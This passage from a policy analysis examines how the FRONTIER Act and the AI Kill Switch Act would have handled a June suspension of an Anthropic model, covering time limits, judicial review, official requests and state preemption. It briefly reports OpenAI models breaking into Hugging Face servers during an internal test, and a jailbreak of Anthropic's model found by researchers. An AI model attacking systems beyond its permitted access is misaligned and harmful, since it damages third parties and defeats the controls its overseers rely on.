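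Anthropic's defence that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws might not have been enough under the bill. The bill covers help that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic because anyone could use GPT-5.5. But it excludes the risk from publicly accessible information only if people can get that information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A court could take this to mean that Congress did not want developers to defend one dangerous model by pointing to another. The sponsors should clarify this, because developers will raise the defence almost every time.

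The FRONTIER Act's time limits would have come too late to help Anthropic, because Fable 5 was back on 1 July. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 12 June, Lutnick could have taken until 12 July to decide, and the provisional order could have lasted until 19 July. Without a hearing, it could have lasted until 27 July. Even the shorter period, five weeks, is a long suspension for a product that earns much of its money in its first months, and courts could have reviewed the order during that time only on constitutional grounds. The public would have seen no official document until Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, because the bill requires publication of rescissions but not of provisional orders.

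The bill would have made more difference to how the episode ended. Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to a set of promises from Anthropic. Under the bill, he would have to rescind an order as soon as the developer met the order's stated conditions or the imminent risk was gone. He could not keep the model offline to get other favours, though he could still ask for them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given the government no power to act in June. A jailbroken model arguably pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, but the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing. The same exclusion could cause trouble in the case that alarmed Congress most, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI could argue that this was structured testing, and the government would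 answer that a test stops being one when the model attacks somebody else's servers. The bill is unclear on this point.

Lutnick could have sent his letter even under this bill, which adds a new power without removing any existing one. The FRONTIER Act is meant to close other routes. Its section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed on that ground. Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence in his letter, and he could argue that this was an ordinary export matter that involved no imminent catastrophe.

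### What the bills leave out

Conner wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply to both open-weight and closed models, whatever legal authority the government uses. That would deal with the export loophole. Under these rules, the government would have had to disclose the June order and its reasons immediately, whereas the public learned the contents of the letter from a leaked copy. Anthropic could have asked a judge to examine the order and the reasons within days. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, so challengers have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers.

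The override would have been useless in June, as Congress does not act in 19 days. It is also weaker than it sounds, because since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in INS v. Chadha, Congress cannot cancel an executive action by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. For long restrictions, it would be better to let the order expire after a few months unless Congress votes to extend it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary renew an order every 90 days indefinitely, though he needs a new finding each time. Requiring a vote by Congress would be a firmer check, but a deadlocked Congress could allow the release of a dangerous model.

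The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to the open statutory procedure that Anthropic asked for in June. Anthropic would benefit from such a law because it suffered more than any other company from the lack of one, and because it is a large developer that can afford the assessors and lawyers.

Neither bill deals well with official requests, as opposed to orders. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and a company that fears a future order will seldom sue over a request. The FRONTIER Act's ban on other actions that limit a model might cover requests, but a developer would have to be willing to test that in court. Requiring officials to publish every request to delay or restrict a release, with its date and reason, would probably be more effective. They could leave out technical details, as the bill already allows for orders.

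The bills also lack rules for how officials pick trusted partners, so Conner's example of the two party committees would remain possible under both. A law against favouritism would need to make officials publish their criteria, give written reasons for a refusal, and treat models with similar capabilities alike or explain why not. Courts already consider unexplained differences in treatment when they decide whether an agency acted arbitrarily, but under the FRONTIER Act a developer would have to wait for a final order to raise the point.

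### Prospects in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of both will probably have to reintroduce them.

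Another problem with the FRONTIER Act is that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The new version overrides fewer, which partly meets his objection.

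Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the incoming members to want heavier regulation and the president to veto it. Londono hopes this will lead to a modest law that both can accept. Trump has said he prefers a light touch, so a bill that lets developers release models without permission should suit him. But section 8 would take away some of the freedom his officials used in June, and overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses.
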